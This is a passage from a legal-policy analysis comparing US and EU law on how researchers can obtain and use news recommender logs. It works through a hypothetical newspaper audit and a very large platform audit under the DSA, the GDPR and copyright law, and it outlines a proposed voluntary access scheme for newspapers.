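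EU and German law protect companies from some consequences of looking for problems or reporting them. Under Article 7 DSA, a platform doesn't lose its protection from liability for users' posts merely because it searches for illegal content in good faith, but it still has to act on what it finds. German law bars authorities from using a company's compulsory report of a data breach to fine it, unless the company consents to that use. The EU's AI Act lets companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith don't face administrative fines under the act, but they remain liable for harm to others.

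The EU can offer platforms so little protection from audit findings because Article 40 DSA does not depend on their goodwill. Without that protection, however, a platform has more reason to contest a request when the data might lead to a fine. European researchers who want a newspaper's logs still have to persuade it to share them, and they cannot promise it any protection from what they find.

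## Two audits taken through the laws

European researchers can ask a regulator for a large platform's logs, but they have to ask a newspaper directly for its logs. Two hypothetical audits illustrate the difference.

In case A, a university asks a national newspaper with 300,000 subscribers for six months of impression logs covering an election campaign and for the text of the articles. The university wants to know whether the app stops showing politics to subscribers who rarely click on it. In case B, the university wants to know how a very large platform ranked news in its feed during the same campaign. It plans to combine the platform's internal logs with public posts that it scrapes itself.

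Whether the university is American or European, it has to obtain the text and the logs, link them, analyse them, publish the results and share the material with anyone who wants to repeat the study.

### Case A: a newspaper with 300,000 subscribers

Suppose the app recommended 50,000 articles in those six months, 15,000 of them from news agencies. The newspaper can let the university copy its own 35,000 articles, but its licence from the agencies probably doesn't let it pass on theirs. A European university that subscribes to the newspaper can copy all 50,000 for text mining under Article 3 of the Copyright Directive, without permission from the newspaper or the agencies. An American university would have to rely on fair use, and the subscription contract could still forbid the copying. If it had to break a digital lock, it could use the text-mining exemption only for copies that it owned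 or had licensed permanently. Either university is liable if it misjudges its rights.

Only the newspaper can supply old versions of its articles. News sites rewrite headlines and stories during the day, so a researcher who downloads them months later may label text that most readers never saw.

The logs are harder to get, and no law in the US or the EU gives the university a right to them. If each subscriber opens the app 20 times a month and sees 30 stories each time, six months of logs contain about 1.08 billion entries.

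EU law allows the newspaper to share the logs if it has a lawful basis under the GDPR, qualifies for an exception for data that reveal political opinions, and has adequate safeguards. The Digital Omnibus seems unlikely to make this harder, because the Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), keeps the presumption that research is a compatible use. The newspaper could also send the histories of only 30,000 randomly chosen subscribers. The university would still get about 108 million entries, and a leak would expose a tenth as many people.

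The United States has no general federal privacy law, so an American newspaper mainly has to check state law and its own privacy policy. The FTC can treat a broken privacy promise as deceptive. Video records are riskier because the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 lets courts award at least $2,500 to each person whose video viewing a company reveals. Readers have sued news publishers under this law. If all 300,000 subscribers won $2,500 each, the newspaper would owe $750 million. Replacing names with random codes should defeat most such claims, but a cautious newspaper would leave video out of the log.

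If the newspaper refuses, European subscribers can ask for their own records and give them to the university. Article 15 GDPR entitles them to a copy of their personal data, which probably includes the stories the app showed them if the newspaper stores that list under their account. California gives its residents a similar right against larger companies. But if 600 subscribers volunteer, the university gets records for only 0.2% of all subscribers, and the volunteers are probably unusually interested in news.

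This route may also narrow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A newspaper might argue that gathering evidence for an audit is such an abuse. The European Parliament may resist the change. Its draft report largely preserves safeguards for people's rights over their data, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

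The university needs a key to link the logs to the articles, because the log will probably identify each story only by a number. Linking also makes the data more sensitive. A list of article numbers reveals very little about a reader, but once the researchers have labelled each article's viewpoint, it may reveal how the reader votes. A European university therefore needs its own GDPR exception for political data, and it is responsible for keeping the linked file safe. American law leaves this mostly to the contract, which should forbid the researchers from identifying anyone.

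The analysis itself raises few new legal problems, but the researchers still need the newspaper to explain the log's columns and list the changes it made to the recommender during the campaign.

The university can publish percentages and labels as long as nobody can identify a reader from them. The newspaper has no say over what is published unless the contract gives it one, but it could sue if it thought the findings were false. Many American states have anti-SLAPP laws (short for "strategic lawsuits against public participation"), which let judges quickly dismiss weak lawsuits over speech on public issues. The judge who dismissed X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate applied California's. A 2024 EU directive requires similar protection, but only in cross-border cases, so it may not help a university that audits a newspaper in its own country.

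A second university that wants to repeat the study gets some help from copyright law with the articles, but none with the logs. To use the logs, it needs its own legal basis under the GDPR, if it is in the EU, and the agreement of the newspaper, which can refuse if it disliked the first study.

### Case B: a very large platform's feed

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, requires the university, like other researchers, to consider whether public posts would be enough before it applies for internal data. Public posts would show which stories news outlets posted and how often people shared them, but not how the platform ranked those stories for different readers. The university therefore has a good reason to ask for internal data.

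Article 40(12) DSA entitles a European university to the public posts, in real time where that is technically possible, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. If the platform refuses and the university scrapes the posts, the university can cite the Commission's decision against X. Article 3 of the Copyright Directive covers the university's copies, but it still has to handle the authors' personal data as the GDPR requires.

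The university might also want to sue the platform for access. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the case law has not settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court. In February 2025, however, a Berlin court issued an interim ruling ordering X to give public data to Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, before the German election.

An American university can probably rely on fair use to copy public posts, and courts have not applied the CFAA to pages open to everyone. But the platform can block the university's accounts. It can also sue the university for breach of contract, because Congress has not passed the immunity that Senator Coons drafted.

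A European university would apply for the internal logs under Article 40(4) DSA and present the audit as research on a risk to civic discourse. No regulator had approved such an application by mid-September 2026. Bruns reports that regulators go back and forth with applicants several times before considering approval, and that applicants must meet ISO 27001, an international security standard.

Goanta and Iamnitchi advise that two universities applying together also need to agree on how to divide liability for a data leak. Their own application fell under Irish law even though they filed it in the Netherlands, so a Dutch university may need advice on Irish administrative law.

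An American university has no right to the platform's logs under American law, but it can apply for them under the DSA, because applicants need not be based in the EU. The European Commission says regulators may take longer to decide when an application involves international data transfers. The data would also have to concern risks in the EU, so the university could learn how the feed treated French voters but not American ones.

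The university should plan how to link the logs and the posts before it applies. If the platform replaces post IDs with random codes, nobody can match the log to the scraped posts. If the log stays on a secure server, the researchers need permission to bring their labelled posts in. The application should ask for the original post IDs and for this permission, because the regulator's order sets the terms of access. Some posts in the log will be missing from the scraped collection because users have deleted them, and the researchers should report how many.

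The DSA restricts the analysis to systemic risks and the platform's measures against them, so the researchers could not use the logs to advise a rival platform on its ranking.

They must publish the results free of charge, while protecting users' personal data. The findings could also create a problem for the platform under the GDPR. The EDPB does not rule out that choosing what to show a user is a "decision" under Article 22, notably when it can seriously affect them. Article 22 lets companies make such decisions by software alone only in limited circumstances, so the audit could interest data protection authorities as well as the Commission.

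A second university has to apply separately for the internal data. Peer reviewers cannot see the data either, so Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that very sensitive research may need new forms of review. Scraped posts are easier to share. The team can publish its code and a list of post IDs, and others can collect whatever posts are still online.

### The two cases compared

| Case and step | Rule in the US | Rule in the EU | Who remains liable | What depends on the firm |
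|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: obtain text | Fair use; text-mining exemption for permanent copies | Article 3, Copyright Directive | University | Old versions of articles; in the US, contract terms |
| A: obtain logs | No access right; sharing generally lawful within state law and the privacy policy | No access right; sharing lawful if it meets the GDPR | Newspaper for the transfer; university for its copy | Everything except readers' requests for their own data |
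| A: link | Mainly the contract | GDPR, with an exception for political data | University | The key to the article numbers |
| A: analyse | Fair use; text-mining exemption | Article 3, Copyright Directive; GDPR research rules | University | Explanations of the log; a list of changes to the recommender |
| A: publish | First Amendment; state anti-SLAPP laws | Freedom of expression; anti-SLAPP directive in cross-border cases | University for errors; newspaper for faults revealed | Nothing, unless the contract gives it a say |
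| A: share | Text-mining exemption for remote access to articles; contract for logs | Article 3 for keeping articles, with sharing partly unsettled; GDPR for logs | Each university for its own use | A second team's access to the logs |
| B: obtain posts | Fair use; no CFAA liability for open pages | Article 40(12) DSA; Article 3, Copyright Directive; GDPR | University | In the US, whether it blocks or sues; in the EU, how promptly it complies |
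| B: obtain logs | No access right | Article 40(4) DSA | Platform if it sends more than the regulator ordered; university for security | In the US, everything; in the EU, whether the records still exist |
| B: link | Mainly the contract | The regulator's order; GDPR | University | In the US, matching post IDs; in the EU, little if the order covers them |
| B: analyse | Fair use for posts; contract for any logs | Article 40(4) DSA, for systemic risks only | University | Clear documentation |
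| B: publish | First Amendment; state anti-SLAPP laws | Article 40(8) DSA, which requires publication | University for errors; platform for faults revealed | In the US, any contract terms; in the EU, nothing |
| B: share | Contract for logs; fair use for posts | New application for logs; copyright and GDPR limits for posts | Each university for its own use | In the US, access to the logs; in the EU, whether the records still exist |

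In case A, the newspaper can stop the main study in either the US or the EU by refusing to supply its logs. In case B, only the US version of the study depends so heavily on the company.

### Why newspapers fall outside the access laws

The newspaper is far below the DSA's size threshold, but Article 40 would not cover a much bigger newspaper either. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores and publishes material at its users' request, whereas a newspaper publishes what its editors choose. The DSA's preamble treats the comment section of an online newspaper as a minor feature that does not make the newspaper a platform.

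In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, and Reddit and Roblox, as platforms, to the list of services that researchers can study, according to Peers. Once the DSA's duties apply to ChatGPT, a European university can seek internal data on how its search function presents news, but not on how the largest newspaper in the university's country does.

Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek looked for a solution in two other EU laws. The Data Act gives people access to data from connected devices they use, such as cars and fitness trackers, and lets public authorities demand data from companies in cases of exceptional need. The device rules do not cover the records of a news app's recommender. A public university might count as a public authority, but outside an emergency it could demand only non-personal data, which excludes individual reading histories, and only for a specific public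 task set out in law.

According to the Council of the EU (2026), the Data Governance Act covers the reuse of protected data held by public bodies, services that help people and companies share data, and organisations that manage data given for the public good. The rules on reuse don't apply to private newspapers, which aren't public bodies, and van Drunen and Vrijenhoek point out that Article 3(2) exempts public broadcasters. The rest of the law helps researchers only when someone has already decided to share data.

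The Digital Omnibus would merge the Data Governance Act into the Data Act, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The bill seems unlikely to add a right to access newspapers' logs. The Council of the EU presidency rejected a group of amendments, describing the bill as "a targeted simplification exercise", and declined to reopen the substance of the two laws.

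Newspaper audits are thus in much the same position as platform audits were before the DSA. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states that access to platforms' internal data then depended on voluntary initiatives, which "resulted in limited research possibilities".

### Data for building alternative recommenders

Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek want researchers to be able to build news recommenders as well as audit them. They think Article 40 DSA probably does not allow the building. Researchers could use it to examine how varied a platform's training data are, but they must use the data to understand the platform's effects and its measures against risk.

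The wording arguably allows researchers to build an alternative recommender, at least as an experiment. They may assess whether a platform's measures are adequate, and one way to do so is to test on its logs whether a different ranking would have reduced the risk. Giving the finished recommender to a newspaper would be much harder to justify, because the law allows access for the "sole purpose" of studying the platform's risks and measures.

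Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek want several datasets from different countries and periods, because they think one better dataset would not be enough. They want these datasets to focus on public affairs, follow many returning readers over a long time, and label each article's topic, viewpoint, style and format. A recommender trained on the readers of one site reflects their politics and their response to that site's layout. Microsoft's MIND, the most widely used dataset, dates from 2019, and 47% of its news items are about the United States.

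Commercial publishers have little reason to pay for good data. But the European Convention on Human Rights makes states the "ultimate guarantor" of media diversity, and van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that this duty now extends to supplying such data. They propose that public service media, such as national broadcasters, should supply it. Many of these organisations must by law offer varied content, and several already run recommenders that could generate the data. The European Broadcasting Union, which represents them, could coordinate the work.

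The Commission offered €8 million in 2022 for a shared "media data space", but van Drunen and Vrijenhoek doubt that pooling existing records would solve the problem. Apps differ in layout, software and goals, so meaningful patterns are hard to find in their combined logs. They think the data space would be more useful for setting common standards.

Their proposal is a promising way to get data for building recommenders. A national law could make supplying data part of a broadcaster's job, which would give the broadcaster a clearer legal basis under the GDPR. The broadcaster should keep individual histories on a secure server, though, because a public release could repeat AOL's mistake. Its data would not help much with case A, because the university could compare the newspaper's recommender with the broadcaster's only if it already had the newspaper's logs.

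### What a law for case A would need

A voluntary scheme would avoid giving governments a new way to pressure editors. A newspaper that joined would get legal protection and, in return, would have to admit, for a fixed number of years, every team that an independent body approved.

Most of the necessary clauses already exist in some form, though often for other industries or only in American bills.

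| Subject | Clause | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Researchers at universities and other research organisations who are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding | Yes, for very large platforms: Article 40(8) DSA |
| Who qualifies | Newspapers that join voluntarily but must then admit every approved team | No clear precedent |
| Data | Impression logs, the key to the articles and a list of changes to the recommender | Partly: the DSA's delegated act covers users' exposure histories and test results |
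| Purpose | Studying how a recommender affects public debate | Yes, for very large platforms: Article 40(4) DSA |
| Purpose | Building and testing alternative recommenders | Not for news; EU health-data law has a similar clause |
| Claims against the researcher | No copyright claim over text mining, and no contract term that forbids it | Yes, in the EU: Articles 3 and 7, Copyright Directive |
| Claims against the researcher | No contract or fraud claim over test accounts used to check the log | Only in the 2023 PATA bill, for platforms |
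| Claims against the researcher | Early dismissal of weak lawsuits over the findings | Yes, in many US states and in cross-border EU cases |
| Claims against the newspaper | No claim by readers, news agencies or business partners over the transfer alone | For platforms, only in PATA; in force for US cybersecurity warnings |
| Claims against the newspaper | Lower penalties from regulators if it corrects a fault, with readers' own claims intact | Yes, in US environmental policy |
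| Losing protection | Researchers who stop meeting the conditions lose access, after a chance to respond | Yes, for very large platforms: Article 40(10) DSA |
| Losing protection | Researchers who deliberately identify readers lose immunity | Partly: the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes such conduct a crime |
| Losing protection | A newspaper that falsifies records or hides a change to its recommender loses its protection | No clear precedent |
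| Supervision | An independent regulator approves teams and settles disputes over data | Yes, for very large platforms: Article 40 DSA |
| Supervision | The body that runs the scheme cannot punish newspapers | Yes, in aviation: NASA's reporting scheme |

From March 2029, the health-data law, the European Health Data Space Regulation, will require hospitals and many companies to make health data available for approved purposes, including research that trains and tests algorithms. A news law could include the same research purpose without requiring anyone to share data.

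Congress could bar readers' claims over the transfer more easily than a national parliament in the EU, which cannot take away the GDPR's right to compensation. An EU law could instead make the transfer lawful. Article 40 DSA does this by imposing a legal obligation, but a duty that a newspaper accepted voluntarily may not count as one. Legislators could assign participating newspapers a task in the public interest, which is another legal basis under the GDPR. Readers would keep their right to object and could still sue a newspaper that ignored the safeguards.

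Under the rule on falsified records, a newspaper that accidentally left readers out of its data, as Facebook apparently did, should keep its protection if it corrected the data quickly. Without that exception, fear of making an honest error might deter newspapers from joining. A newspaper that deliberately removed embarrassing records should lose protection for the whole project, including the transfer.

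The duty to admit every approved team is the hardest clause to make work, because newspapers can stay out of the scheme or leave when their term ends. Public funders could make participation a condition of grants for news technology, but that would bring back some of the government pressure that a voluntary scheme is meant to avoid.
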